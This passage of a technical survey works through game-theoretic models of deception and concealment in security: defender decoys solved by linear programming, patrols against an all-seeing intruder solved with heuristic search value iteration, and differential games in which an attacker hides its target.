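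The last line makes w a payoff, averaged over the possible real assets, that the defender can expect whatever the attacker does. Every line is linear because b(k) is a fixed number.

With two steps left, the belief at the last step depends on what the defender did at the previous step. The last line then multiplies the probabilities chosen at one step by those chosen at the next, so the program is no longer linear.

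### A change of variables

Pan and colleagues restore linearity by choosing different unknowns. Let z_k(h, v) be the joint probability that asset k is real, that play follows history h, and that the defender then reinforces v, supposing that the attacker makes the moves recorded in h. At the start, with prior b_0 and empty history h_0,

z_k(h_0, v) = b_0(k) x_k(h_0, v)

Now let h′ be history h followed by the attacker's move u from node s, the reinforcement v, and the attacker's arrival at node s′. If the move leads to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, u), then

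z_k(h′, v′) = P(s′ | s, u) z_k(h, v) x_k(h′, v′)

The probabilities x_k(h′, v′) add up to 1 over v′, so the z's at one step have a simple link to those at the step before:

Σ_v′ z_k(h′, v′) = P(s′ | s, u) z_k(h, v)

This link is linear, and the program needs no other. Once it has the z's, the defender recovers its strategy by division:

x_k(h, v) = z_k(h, v) / Σ_v′ z_k(h, v′)

If the sum is zero, a defender whose real asset is k never reaches h by following its own plan, so Pan and colleagues use equal probabilities.

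A small example of the method has two assets, A and B, and A is real with probability 0.2. The defender reinforces one of them, and the attacker sees which before striking one. The defender gains 1 if it reinforces the real asset. It loses 2 if the attacker strikes a real A, 4 if the attacker strikes a real B, and nothing if the attacker strikes a decoy.

There are four z's. Those for a real A, z_A(A) and z_A(B), add up to 0.2, and those for a real B, z_B(A) and z_B(B), add up to 0.8. The defender maximises

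z_A(A) + z_B(B) + w(A) + w(B)

where w(v) is what it expects from the strike that follows a reinforcement of v. The attacker chooses the more damaging strike, so w(v) can be at most −2z_A(v) and at most −4z_B(v).

The solution is z_A(A) = 0.2, z_A(B) = 0, z_B(A) = 0.1 and z_B(B) = 0.7. The defender always reinforces A if A is real, and reinforces A with probability 0.1/0.8 = 1/8 if B is real. An attacker who sees A reinforced therefore believes that A is real with probability 0.2/0.3 = 2/3. The attacker expects damage of 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 at A and 4 × 1/3 = 4/3 at B, so it is indifferent between the two. The defender's payoff is 0.9 − 0.4 − 2.8 = −2.3. A defender who always reinforced the real asset would get −2.6, and one who always reinforced B would get −2.4.

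### The full program and its dual

For a longer game, the program has one number w(h) for every history, and the defender maximises w(h_0). For every history h and every move u that the attacker could make there,

w(h) ≤ Σ_k Σ_v z_k(h, v) r_k(h, u, v) + Σ_v Σ_s′ w(h′)

The first sum is the payoff from the current step, and the second is the payoff from all later steps. At the last step there is no second sum. The z's already include the probability of each history, so the w's do too, and the program can add them without weighting them again.

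The attacker's strategy comes from the dual. Every linear program has a dual, a second program with one unknown for each constraint of the original, and the two have the same optimal value. In the attacker's program, the unknowns include η(h, u), the probability that the attacker makes all its moves in h and then makes move u. The program also has a number q_k(h_0) for each asset, which is the most that a defender whose real asset is k can get against the attacker's plan. The attacker minimises the average

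Σ_k b_0(k) q_k(h_0)

In the small example, the attacker strikes B whenever it sees B reinforced. When it sees A reinforced, it strikes A with probability 1/4 and B otherwise. A defender whose real asset is A then gets 1 − 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 by reinforcing A. A defender whose real asset is B gets 1 − 4 = −3 by reinforcing B and −4 × 3/4 = −3 by bluffing with A, so it is willing to mix the two. The defender's average payoff is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−3) = −2.3, the same value as before.

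The attacker's unknowns do not include a belief. The attacker cannot influence its own future beliefs, because only the defender's choices depend on which asset is real.

### When deception pays

Pan and colleagues call deception purposeful if the defender deceives only when this improves its own payoff. They contrast this with earlier methods that maximise some separate measure of how misled the attacker is. The program above includes no reward for confusing the attacker, so its solution includes a bluff only if the bluff improves the defender's payoff.

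Changing the losses in the small example changes who bluffs, or whether anyone does:

| Loss from a strike on a real A, a real B | Best plan if A is real | Best plan if B is real | Payoff | Payoff from always reinforcing the real asset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | Reinforce A | Reinforce A with probability 1/8, otherwise B | −2.3 | −2.6 |
| 4, 2 | Reinforce B | Reinforce B | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| 1/2, 1/2 | Reinforce A | Reinforce B | 0.5 | 0.5 |

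When losing B would do more harm than losing A, a rare bluff at A is enough to deter a strike there. When losing A would do more harm, the defender would have to bluff so often that it does better to reinforce B in every case and leave the attacker with its prior. In the last row, the defender gains more from a reinforcement than it loses from a strike, so it has no reason to hide anything.

Maximising the attacker's uncertainty would be a mistake even in the first row. A defender whose real asset is B would have to bluff with probability 1/4 to bring the attacker's belief to exactly 1/2 when it sees A reinforced. The defender's average payoff would then be −2.4, no better than if it always reinforced B.

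### Earlier programs and the size of the tree

Pan and colleagues build on a linear program in joint probabilities that Li and Shamma published in 2014. Li, Langbort and Shamma restate that program for stochastic games, in which the state can change from step to step. In their model, only the informed player sees the state, and only that player's actions affect it. *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games* (Li and Shamma, 2017) treats the case in which the state never changes and gives programs for both players.

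The sequence form, a general method from the 1990s, already solved such games with a linear program about as large as the game tree. Li and Shamma made the program smaller by showing that neither player needs to remember the uninformed player's past moves, because those moves carry no information about the state and do not change the game that remains.

The example is a network with two channels, one of capacity 3 and one of capacity 1. Only the network knows which is which. In each of three rounds, the network sends its traffic through one channel, while an attacker either blocks a channel, for a penalty of 1, or just watches. The attacker can see which channel is in use but cannot measure how much gets through. Ignoring the attacker's past moves reduces the number of histories to plan for from 43 to 7. The network's program has 35 variables and 65 constraints.

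At even odds, the value of this game to the network is 6.57 over the three rounds, compared with 5 if the attacker knew the capacities. The network uses its better channel with probability 0.64 in the first round and, in most cases, with certainty in the last. It can get close to the optimum with a very simple plan. If it chooses its channel by coin toss for two rounds and then uses the better one, it gets 2 + 2 + 2.5 = 6.5.

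The same saving is not possible in the decoy game, because the attacker's moves determine its position and how soon it can reach each asset. Histories must therefore include both players' moves. For each history, with n candidate assets, the defender's program has 1 + n² variables and, besides the nonnegativity constraints on the z's, n constraints plus one for each move available to the attacker.

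The number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. If there are two assets and the attacker always has three moves, each with only one possible result, every history has six possible successors. After ten steps there would be about 60 million histories, each with five variables. The game ends when the attacker reaches an asset, which eliminates many of these histories, but a longer horizon soon makes the program too large to solve.

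Work on related games suggests ways to reduce the computational burden. In the stochastic games of Li and colleagues, the informed player can keep track of only the current belief and the number of steps left, solving a new program at each step. For endless games in which later payoffs count for less, Li and Shamma cut the game off after N steps and prove that the error shrinks exponentially as N grows. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (2026) cites a result for games with continuous movement, such as pursuit, where the informed player never needs to randomise over more actions than there are types. A defender with two candidate assets would then need to randomise over at most two actions at a time, however many were available.

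### A four-by-four grid

Pan and colleagues tested their program on a 4 × 4 grid with two candidates, Asset 0 and Asset 1. The prior is 0.2 for Asset 0 and 0.8 for Asset 1. The defender earns 1 for every step in which it reinforces the real asset, until the attacker reaches a candidate. If that candidate is the real asset, the defender loses 25. The attacker has ten steps.

If the attacker knew the real asset, it would take the shortest path there while the defender reinforced it at every step. The defender would then get −19 if Asset 0 were real and −21 if Asset 1 were, which implies paths of six and four steps. The average is

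0.2 × (−19) + 0.8 × (−21) = −20.6

With the secret, the value of the game is −16.68. The difference of 3.92 is 19% of 20.6.

At the first step, the defender reinforces Asset 0 with probability 0.71 if it is real and 0.16 if it is a decoy. An attacker who sees this reinforcement revises its belief in Asset 0 to

(0.2 × 0.71) / (0.2 × 0.71 + 0.8 × 0.16) = 0.142 / 0.270 ≈ 0.53

If the attacker sees Asset 1 reinforced instead, its belief falls to 0.058/0.730, or about 0.08. The defender has split the prior of 0.2 into two beliefs, in the sense of Aumann and Maschler.

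Pan and colleagues follow one path on which the defender keeps reinforcing Asset 0. After the first step it does so whichever asset is real, so the attacker learns nothing more and its belief stays at 0.53. The attacker then reaches a node where it has to choose between the two assets. The defender's total payoffs from that choice are:

| | Asset 0 is real | Asset 1 is real |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker goes to Asset 0 | −19 | 1 |
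| Attacker goes to Asset 1 | 4 | −25 |

The point of indifference is a belief of 26/49, or about 0.531, where the defender expects about −9.6 from either choice. The defender reveals just enough at the first step to bring the attacker to this belief, then reveals nothing more until the attacker has to choose.

The bluff helps the defender only slightly. Since the attacker is indifferent, we can suppose it goes to Asset 1. Compared with a defender who always reinforces Asset 1, the defender on this path gains 4 when Asset 0 is real (probability 0.142) and loses 4 when Asset 1 is real (probability 0.128). The expected gain is therefore 0.57 and the expected loss 0.51.

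### Testing the equilibrium

To check the solution, Pan and colleagues replaced one player's strategy at a time with a simpler one. When both players follow the equilibrium, the defender's payoff is −16.68. It stayed the same when the attacker went straight to Asset 1 and ignored every reinforcement. It rose to −8.32 when the attacker moved at random, and to −0.85 when the attacker went straight to the less likely asset. The reinforcements carry information about the real asset, but the attacker can do no better by using it than by ignoring it.

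The middle column of the next table gives their results for defenders who depart from the equilibrium. The right-hand column, which follows from the path lengths, gives the payoff after the attacker adapts to the new rule.

| Defender's rule | Against the equilibrium attacker | Against an attacker who adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | −16.68 | −16.68 |
| Always reinforce the real asset | −16.68 | −20.6 |
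| Always reinforce Asset 1 | −16.76 | −16.8 |
| Always reinforce Asset 0 | −16.80 | −19.2 |
| Choose at random | −16.85 | −18.0 |
| Always reinforce the decoy | −16.88 | −25 |

No departure from equilibrium helps the defender, as the theory requires. The rules look almost equally good in the middle column because the equilibrium attacker randomises in a way that leaves the defender little to gain or lose by switching between them, but they differ much more in what they guarantee.

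The right-hand column also shows that little of the 19% gain comes from bluffing. A defender who always reinforces Asset 1 reveals nothing, needs no linear program, and guarantees a payoff of at least −16.8. That is 3.8 better than when the attacker knows the real asset, and optimized bluffing adds only another 0.12. No strategy could have added much more, because an attacker who goes straight to Asset 1 limits even a defender who reinforces the real asset at every step to 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × (−21) = −16.

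The gain from secrecy depends heavily on the prior, and is larger when the attacker has less idea which asset is real. At even odds, a defender who always reinforced Asset 1 would get −10.5, compared with −20 if the attacker knew the real asset.

### What the model takes for granted

The published test covers one small grid with two assets and a single prior. The program allows any graph and any number of candidates, but Pan and colleagues leave for future work both larger environments and games in which both sides have secrets.

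Both players also have to know the prior, and the equilibrium can be sensitive to it. In the small example with losses of 2 and 4, suppose the attacker starts out believing that A is real with probability 0.21 instead of 0.2. After seeing A reinforced, it believes that A is real with probability 0.68, just above the 2/3 at which it is indifferent, so it always strikes A. A defender whose real asset is A then gets −1 instead of 0.5. The defender's average payoff is still −2.3 if A is the true asset a fifth of the time, but that average may matter little to a defender with only one asset to protect.

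As in Aumann and Maschler's repeated games, the attacker must not see the payoffs during play. A real attacker might still learn something about them, for example by noticing that the new equipment at one site is never switched on.

Decoys are unusually effective in this game because the attacker gets only one attempt. When it reaches a decoy, the game ends and the defender avoids the loss of 25. If the attacker could continue from the decoy, it would know where the real asset was, at least when there were only two candidates, and the decoy would have delayed the attack only by the time the attacker took to get from one to the other.

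## Patrols watched by an intruder who sees everything

In the decoy game, the defender held the secret and play ended after a fixed number of steps. In a patrol, the intruder usually knows more, because they can watch the patrol the whole time, while the patrol may not know whether someone has already broken in. A patrol may also go on for months. The number of possible histories has no limit, so a linear program with variables for every history, like the one for the decoy game, no longer works.

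### The basic patrolling game

*Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals* (Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti, 2015) describes the standard model. The area is a graph whose nodes are places and whose edges are the routes between them. Some nodes are targets, and each target t has a value π(t) between 0 and 1 and a penetration time d(t), the number of turns an intrusion takes. On each turn the patrol moves to a neighbouring node. The intruder sees where the patrol is and either waits or attacks a target. If the patrol visits that target during the next d(t) turns, it catches the intruder, and the defender gets 1 and the intruder 0. Otherwise the intruder gets π(t) and the defender gets 1 − π(t). The payoffs always add up to 1, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game.

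Suppose a patrol guards three nodes in a line, called Left, Middle and Right. The two ends are targets worth 1 each, and an intrusion takes three turns. If the patrol walks back and forth on a fixed route, an intruder can enter Left just as the patrol leaves it. The patrol spends the next three turns at Middle, Right and Middle, and returns one turn too late, so the intruder always succeeds.

If the patrol instead tosses a coin whenever it reaches Middle, it catches this intruder half the time. No plan does better, because each time the patrol leaves an end, it can visit only one end during the next three turns, and an intruder who knows the plan attacks the end the patrol is less likely to visit.

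If an alarm named the target under attack, the patrol could wait at Middle and catch every intruder. Basilico and colleagues prove that when an alarm detects every attack and never sounds falsely, the best plan is to stay in one place and respond to signals, even if the signals give only a rough location. Staying put can still be best when the alarm misses some attacks. Finding the best response to a rough signal is computationally hard on a general graph.

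### Private payoffs as a hidden state

Suppose one end is worth 1 and the other 1/2, and only the intruder knows which is which. The state of the game can include which end is worth more, along with the patrol's position and the progress of any attack. A random draw sets the more valuable end at the start, and it never changes. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) applies the same kind of game to a planner who knows only that one of several models of its environment is correct.

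If the patrol knew that Left was the valuable end, it would turn left at Middle with probability 2/3. The expected loss would then be 1/3 at either end. If it only believes this with probability 0.8, the same plan is still best, but its expected loss rises to

0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 2/3 = 0.4

The prior plays the same role here as it did against the list of attacker types at the airport, but a patrol may also see things during play that change its belief.

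### The one-sided game

A one-sided partially observable stochastic game is a general model of such contests. It consists of

- a set of states S, and an initial belief b over them;
- a set of actions for each player, written a for the patrol and a′ for the intruder;
- a set of observations O that the patrol can receive;
- the probability T(o, s′ | s, a, a′) that the patrol observes o and the state changes from s to s′;
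- the patrol's reward R(s, a, a′), which is also the intruder's loss;
- a discount factor γ below 1, by which each turn's delay reduces the value of a reward.

On each turn the intruder sees the state, and then both players act at the same time. The patrol remembers its own actions and observations, but doesn't see the state, the intruder's action or its own reward. The intruder sees all of these once the turn is over. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) applies the model to computer networks and describes it as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) with two controllers. An ordinary POMDP has only one decision-maker, who acts without fully seeing the state.

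Even this intruder does not see the patrol's next move in advance. Horák and Bošanský (2016), in *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games*, show how much this matters with an example in which one pursuer and one evader can each reach any of three nodes. The evader always escapes if it sees the pursuer's move first, but if they move at the same time, a pursuer who picks a node at random catches it with probability 1/3 on each turn.

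### Why one-sidedness helps

When both players see only part of the state, they face Harsanyi's endless regress of beliefs about beliefs. Here the regress stops immediately because the patrol knows that the intruder knows the state, and the intruder can work out the patrol's belief exactly, since it sees everything the patrol sees and knows its own strategy.

If the intruder in state s takes action a′ with probability π(a′ | s), and the patrol plays a and observes o, the new belief is

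b′(s′) = Σ_s Σ_a′ b(s) π(a′ | s) T(o, s′ | s, a, a′) / Pr(o | a)

where Pr(o | a) is the overall probability of that observation.

For an example on the same three-node line, replace the patrol with a drone that can check any one node per turn. An intruder is already inside and can stay where it is or move along one edge. The drone catches it by checking the node where it ends its move. Suppose the drone thinks the intruder is at Left or Right with equal probability, and that from either end it stays with probability 2/3 and otherwise moves to Middle. After the move, the probability of Left is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, the probability of Right is the same, and the probability of Middle is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/3. If the drone checks Left and finds nothing, its new belief is

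(0, 1/3, 1/3) / (2/3) = (0, 1/2, 1/2)

A drone that wrongly assumed the intruder never moves would now be certain that it was at Right.

The value of the game depends only on this belief, because the past affects the future only through the state and what the drone believes about it. The shape of the value function is also simple. With one turn left, and a reward of 1 for a capture, the drone has three plans worth considering. If it checks each node with probability 1/3, it catches the intruder with probability 1/3 wherever the intruder starts. If it checks Left or Middle with equal probability, it catches an intruder who starts at Left half the time, but one who starts at Middle or Right can always avoid it. The third plan is the mirror image. The drone's value is therefore

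V(b) = max(1/3, b(Left)/2, b(Right)/2)

Each plan's payoff is linear in the belief, because an intruder who sees the true state chooses its best reply to that state, and the belief only sets the weights in the average. The defender's value is the highest of these linear payoffs, so it is convex in the belief. This holds for every one-sided game of this kind and matches Aumann and Maschler's result that the informed player's value is concave, since one player's gain is the other's loss.

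### Closing the gap between two bounds

In 2017, Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, used this convexity in the first general algorithm with a guarantee for such games. They adapted heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), a method for POMDPs. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value at every belief and improves them only where the improvement affects the initial belief:

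1. Start the lower bound with the payoff from choosing every action with equal probability. Start the upper bound with the value of an easier game in which the patrol sees everything.
2. At the current belief, solve the game for a single turn twice, using first the lower and then the upper bound as the value of all later play.
3. Add the results to the bounds. The lower bound gains a new linear function, which is the payoff of an actual strategy. The upper bound gains a new point, and convexity extends it to the beliefs between known points.
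4. Among the beliefs that could come next, move to the one where the bounds are too far apart by the largest amount, weighted by the probability of getting there. Repeat from step 2.
5. When no next belief has too large a gap, go back through the beliefs just visited and update each again. Start over from the initial belief until the gap there is at most ε.

The single-turn game in step 2 is a small linear program. As in the decoy game, it becomes linear because it uses joint probabilities. Let z(s, a′) be the probability that the state is s and the intruder plays a′. With the lower bound, the intruder minimises the patrol's payoff V subject to

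Σ_a′ z(s, a′) = b(s) and z(s, a′) ≥ 0, for every state s

V ≥ Σ_s Σ_a′ z(s, a′) R(s, a, a′) + γ Σ_o W(a, o), for every patrol action a

W(a, o) ≥ Σ_s′ α(s′) Σ_s Σ_a′ z(s, a′) T(o, s′ | s, a, a′), for every a, o and α

Here W(a, o) is the value of later play after action a and observation o, already multiplied by the probability of o. Each α is one of the linear functions in the lower bound. The dual of this program gives the patrol's own probabilities.

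The drone example with two turns left shows how the bounds get closer together. The drone earns an undiscounted 1 if it catches the intruder on either turn, and the intruder is equally likely to start at Left or Right. A drone that checks at random catches the intruder with probability 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9. A drone that saw the intruder's position before each turn would catch it with probability 5/7.

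| Step | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial bounds | 0.556 | 0.714 | 0.159 |
| Solve one turn at the initial belief | 0.556 | 0.636 | 0.081 |
| Refine the belief after an empty check of Middle | 0.556 | 0.590 | 0.034 |
| Refine the beliefs after empty checks of Left and Right | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0 |

The algorithm first examines the belief that follows an empty check of Middle, where the intruder is equally likely to be at either end. The upper bound there is 1/2, the value if the drone could see which end the intruder was at. Solving the one-turn game gives the true value, 1/3, which lowers the upper bound at the starting belief. Checking at random is optimal, so in this example the algorithm only has to prove that no plan does better. A user satisfied with an ε of 0.05 could stop one step earlier.

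In discounted games, the permitted gap grows with time because later errors matter less. If γ is 0.95 and the permitted gap is 1 at the start, it is about 1.67 ten turns later. Horák and colleagues subtract a small margin from the permitted gap. Without this margin, the intruder, whose strategy influences which beliefs arise, could keep steering play to new beliefs close to those already refined. With it, refining one belief also makes the gap small enough throughout a small region around that belief. A finite number of these regions covers all the beliefs, so the algorithm must eventually stop.

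The patrol can't just play the best action for its current belief, because it calculated that belief by assuming a particular strategy for the intruder. Suppose the intruder is equally likely to have hidden at Left or Right, and the patrol can check only one. Both choices look equally good, but if the patrol always checks Right, the intruder will always choose Left. A later version of the method therefore also tracks a minimum payoff for each possible state and chooses a strategy each turn that meets all the minimums. Blackwell's method in the repeated games kept a separate score for each type for much the same reason.

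### Grids, checkpoints and patrol routes

Horák and colleagues tested the algorithm on three kinds of game. They scaled payoffs to a range of 100 and set a target gap of 1. In the pursuit games, two pursuers start in one corner of a grid three nodes high and look for an evader who starts in the opposite corner. In the search games, an attacker tries to cross two guarded zones and can pause to clean up its traces. The patrolling games use random graphs in which each possible edge is present with probability 0.25.

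| Game | Results in 2017 | Results with a later implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, 3 × 3 grid (143 states) | 9 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| Pursuit, largest grid solved | 3 × 6, in 3.5 hours | 3 × 7, in 2.9 hours |
| Search, three defenders (4,656 states) | 27 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Search, two defenders (964 states) | 3.5 hours | 11 minutes |
| Patrol, three-turn attacks | Up to 15 nodes, under 12 minutes each | 17 nodes, about 5 minutes |
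| Patrol, four-turn attacks, 10-hour limit | 13 nodes, 60% solved | 17 nodes, 70% solved |

The number of states does not reliably predict how long a game takes to solve. The search game with two defenders has about a fifth as many states as the one with three, yet it took longer because a single defender in the first zone is harder to coordinate with the second. Unsolved games still had usable bounds. The gap between the bounds was 1.245 after ten hours on a 3 × 8 grid, and it averaged 3.77 in the unsolved 17-node patrolling games.

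These patrol areas are small, and games on computer networks are even harder to solve. If an attacker may control any subset of the machines, each extra machine doubles the number of states. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who spreads through a network towards a final target while the defender moves a honeypot from link to link. With 17 machines, this game has 32,769 states. The paper's method replaces the defender's full belief over these states with just the probability that the attacker controls each machine.

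This summary leaves out how the probabilities are related. If each of two machines is compromised with probability 1/2, the attacker might hold either both or neither, or might always hold exactly one. The method lets the attacker choose the belief that is worst for the defender among those consistent with the summary, so the result can understate the defender's value but never overstate it. On 100 random networks of each size from 5 to 10 machines, the loss was at most 1%. The original algorithm ran out of memory on half of the 11-machine networks, while the compact one needed less than a gigabyte even with 17 machines. The 1% figure may not hold for those larger networks, because there was no exact solution to compare with.

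Tomasek, Horak and colleagues, in *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Shortest-Path Games*, extend the approach to games without discounting, in which the uninformed player incurs a penalty every turn until play reaches a target state. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, apply it to an adversary who knows the true state and falsifies what an agent observes, within set limits. They split each turn in two, with a discount factor of √γ for each half. The adversary chooses the observation, and then the agent acts on it. Their algorithm handles small games with known answers and the Atari game Freeway, looking 12 periods ahead. They also prove that in some of these games no single strategy is optimal for every initial belief, even if the agent remembers everything it has observed.

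### What a guarantee against an all-seeing intruder is worth

Horák and Bošanský acknowledge that such a well-informed opponent is rare, but they assume one because a pursuer usually doesn't know what the evader can find out. An intruder may have an accomplice inside or have broken into the system that tracks the guards.

The resulting guarantee holds against any intruder who sees less, because an all-seeing intruder could always ignore the extra information and play the same way. Like any maximin guarantee, it also holds whatever the intruder's own payoffs are. But a patrol that knew the intruder's limits could often do better. In the three-node patrolling game with equal targets, compare the coin-toss patrol with the fixed route when the intruder cannot see the patrol and so attacks at an arbitrary point in its route:

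| Patrol | Chance of catching an intruder who watches | Chance of catching one who cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed route | 0 | 3/4 |
| Coin toss at Middle | 1/2 | 5/8 |

The cautious coin-toss patrol does worse than the fixed route by 1/8 if the intruder sees nothing, but better by 1/2 if the intruder is watching. The coin toss is therefore the better plan whenever the chance that the intruder is watching exceeds 1/5. Assuming that the intruder sees everything is pessimistic in this example, but the defender loses little by it.

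If the model limited the intruder to what it actually sees, each player would again need beliefs about the other's beliefs. Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues (2022), in *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, extend heuristic search to games in which both players see only part of the state, but each side's private history then matters. The one-sided model can also hide too much from the patrol, which favours the intruder. Zheng, Jung and Lin (2021), in *The Stackelberg Equilibrium for One-sided Zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, consider a defender who can detect the intruder's actions, which may then reveal what the intruder knows, as in Aumann and Maschler's repeated games.

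A patrol planned against an intruder who sees everything can still do badly if the model is wrong in other ways. De Nittis and Gatti (2018), in *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets*, study an attacker who can strike several targets, at once or in turn, and so lure the patrol away from the most valuable one. They prove that if the defender misjudges the number of attacking units by just one, in either direction, the ratio between the payoff it could have had and the payoff it gets can be arbitrarily large. They consider the difference between the two payoffs a fairer measure, since the ratio can be huge even when both payoffs are tiny. But the difference also grows with the size of the error.

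## A team attack with a concealed plan

Unlike a patrol that chooses among a few neighbouring nodes at each turn, a football team can change direction and speed continuously, while its opponents watch for signs of the plan. Mathematicians call such contests differential games because differential equations describe the motion. In the games treated here, the attacking side knows the payoffs, while the defending side has only a prior over a few possible payoffs.

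### A race to a hidden target

Hexner published the standard example in 1979. In its simplest version, an attacker and a defender both start at 0 on a line. A target lies at −1 or 1 with equal probability, and only the attacker knows which. Each player chooses its velocity, u for the attacker and v for the defender, and sees how the other moves. Each wants to finish closer to the target than the other does, but moving fast costs effort. The attacker's cost, which is the defender's gain, is

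A² − D² + ∫ (r_1 u² − r_2 v²) dt

Here A and D are the players' final distances from the target, and r_1 and r_2 set how heavily effort is penalized. Suppose the game lasts 2 units of time, with r_1 = 1/4 and r_2 = 1, so the attacker is penalized less for moving.

With time s left, a player at x who knows that the target is at θ should move at velocity (θ − x)/(r + s). A player who uses this rule but heads for some other point y pays an extra cost of d(s)(y − θ)² per unit of time, where

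d(s) = r/(r + s)²

While the attacker hides its target, both players act as if the target were at 0, the average of its two possible positions. That point is 1 away from the real target, so hiding costs the attacker d_1(s) per unit of time and costs the defender d_2(s). At the start these costs are about 0.05 and 0.11. At the very end they are 4 and 1. The attacker can afford to set off late, but not too late. The two costs are equal when

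√r_1 (r_2 + s) = √r_2 (r_1 + s), or s = √(r_1 r_2)

This is 1/2, so the attacker hides until time 1.5 and then runs for the target. The defender sees it move and follows.

| Attacker reveals its target | Attacker's final distance | Defender's final distance | Attacker's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 1/9 | 1/3 | −2/9 |
| At time 1.5 | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Never | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Hiding leaves the attacker further from the target than an open race would, but it sets the defender back more.

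*Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games* (Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule ("2p0s" is short for two-player zero-sum). The attacker reveals its target at the time t that minimizes the total of d_1 − d_2 from the start up to t. Because the rule uses the total and not just the current difference, the attacker should sometimes keep hiding even while hiding hurts it more than the defender. If the attacker were the slower player, with r_1 = 1 and r_2 = 1/4, this would be true for the first 1.5 units of time, and it should hide to the end. The two players would then tie at a cost of 0, whereas an open race would leave the attacker with a cost of 2/9.

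### Revealing at once or little by little

The attacker in this game reveals everything at one moment. Cardaliaguet and Rainer (2008), in *On a continuous time game with incomplete information*, explain when that is best. They treat the informed player as choosing a random path for the opponent's belief p. Any path is allowed if the belief stays constant on average and ends in certainty. The informed player loses H(t, p) per unit of time, which is the rate of loss when both sides act on p alone, and chooses the path with the lowest expected total loss.

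In Hexner's game, with p the defender's belief that the target is at 1,

H(t, p) = 4p(1 − p)(d_1 − d_2)

The factor 4p(1 − p) is 1 at even odds and 0 at certainty, and new information can only lower its average. Since the defender's lost uncertainty cannot be restored, the attacker reveals nothing until the best moment and then reveals its whole plan. The prior affects the size of the attacker's gain but not when the attacker reveals the plan.

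Cardaliaguet and Rainer construct other games in which the belief moves in repeated random jumps, and games with more than two types in which it can drift continuously. In such cases, according to *Games with incomplete information in continuous time and for continuous types* (2012), the informed player has to reveal its information "sparingly" and use randomness to hide what it reveals.

The secret can also be an ability. Milzman and Maity (2026), in *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, study an evader whose controls are 1.5 times as effective along one axis as along the other. The pursuer does not know which axis is the strong one. To hide it, the evader has to move the same way whichever axis is strong, which takes extra effort along the weak axis. Over ten units of time, the pursuer's controls weaken from about 1.0 to 0.2 while the evader's strengthen from about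 0.15 to 0.8. In all four versions tested, the evader's best strategy was to hide its strong axis at first and reveal it partway through. The more abruptly the controls changed strength at time 5, the closer the best time to reveal was to time 5.

Finding that moment takes a search over a single number, but Milzman and Maity allow only complete concealment or complete revelation. They also evaluate the plan before the evader learns its type. An evader that already knows its strong axis might prefer to break the arrangement early, but they leave that question for later work.

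### Why two types need only two actions

In principle, a player who can move at any velocity could randomise over infinitely many actions. Ghimire and colleagues prove that this is never necessary. With I possible payoffs, the informed player needs at most I different actions at any point in the game, and the uninformed player at most I + 1. The theorem rests on these conditions:

- The motion is deterministic, so the players' positions and actions fully determine what happens next.
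- Both players see all positions and actions, and remember them.
- Both know the rules of motion, every possible payoff function and the prior.
- Isaacs' condition holds. At every moment and for every belief, it makes no difference which player picks its action first.

Actions must also be bounded, and payoffs must vary smoothly enough. Isaacs' condition means that neither player has to randomise just to be unpredictable. Hexner's game satisfies it because each player's velocity affects only its own position and effort. Rock-paper-scissors does not satisfy it, and the bound fails there because a player needs three actions even though the game has only one type. *Differential games with asymmetric information and without Isaacs' condition* (Buckdahn, Quincampoix and colleagues, 2014) shows that a game without the condition still has a value if the players may randomise.

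The proof divides time into short steps of length τ and works backwards from the end. Let x be the players' positions, f the rule of motion and l_i the running cost for type i. Ghimire, Xu and Ren (2025), in *Two-Player Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information*, write the attacker's expected cost as

V(t, x, p) = vex [ min_u max_v ( V(t + τ, x + τ f(x, u, v), p) + τ Σ_i p_i l_i(u, v) ) ]

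The expression inside the square brackets is the cost if the attacker reveals nothing during the next step. The operation vex replaces this expression, as a function of the belief p, with its convex envelope. The envelope is convex, rather than concave as in Aumann and Maschler's repeated games, because the informed player here wants to minimize the cost.

With two types, the defender's belief is a single number between 0 and 1, and the cost of revealing nothing is a curve over that interval. Where the curve coincides with its convex envelope, the attacker reveals nothing and plays one action. Where the curve lies above the envelope, the envelope is a straight line between two points on the curve, at beliefs a and b. The attacker achieves this lower cost by acting so that the defender's belief moves to either a or b. The attacker needs only two actions, because Isaacs' condition guarantees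 a single best action at each of these beliefs.

In Hexner's game, the curve is a multiple of 4p(1 − p). Before the critical time, the multiple is negative, so the curve is convex and the attacker conceals its target. Afterwards, the multiple is positive and the curve is concave. Its lower envelope is then the straight line between the endpoints p = 0 and p = 1, so the attacker moves the belief to certainty by taking a different action for each target. With I types, a belief has I − 1 free numbers, and any point on the envelope is a weighted average of at most I points on the surface.

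If each player had U actions at each of K steps, the game tree would have about U^(2K) paths. The theorem reduces this to I^K paths for the attacker's calculation and (I + 1)^K for the defender's. With two types and ten steps, the trees have 1,024 and 59,049 paths, however many actions the players have. They still grow quickly with the number of steps, and at 16 steps the defender's tree has about 43 million paths.

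### The defender's separate calculation

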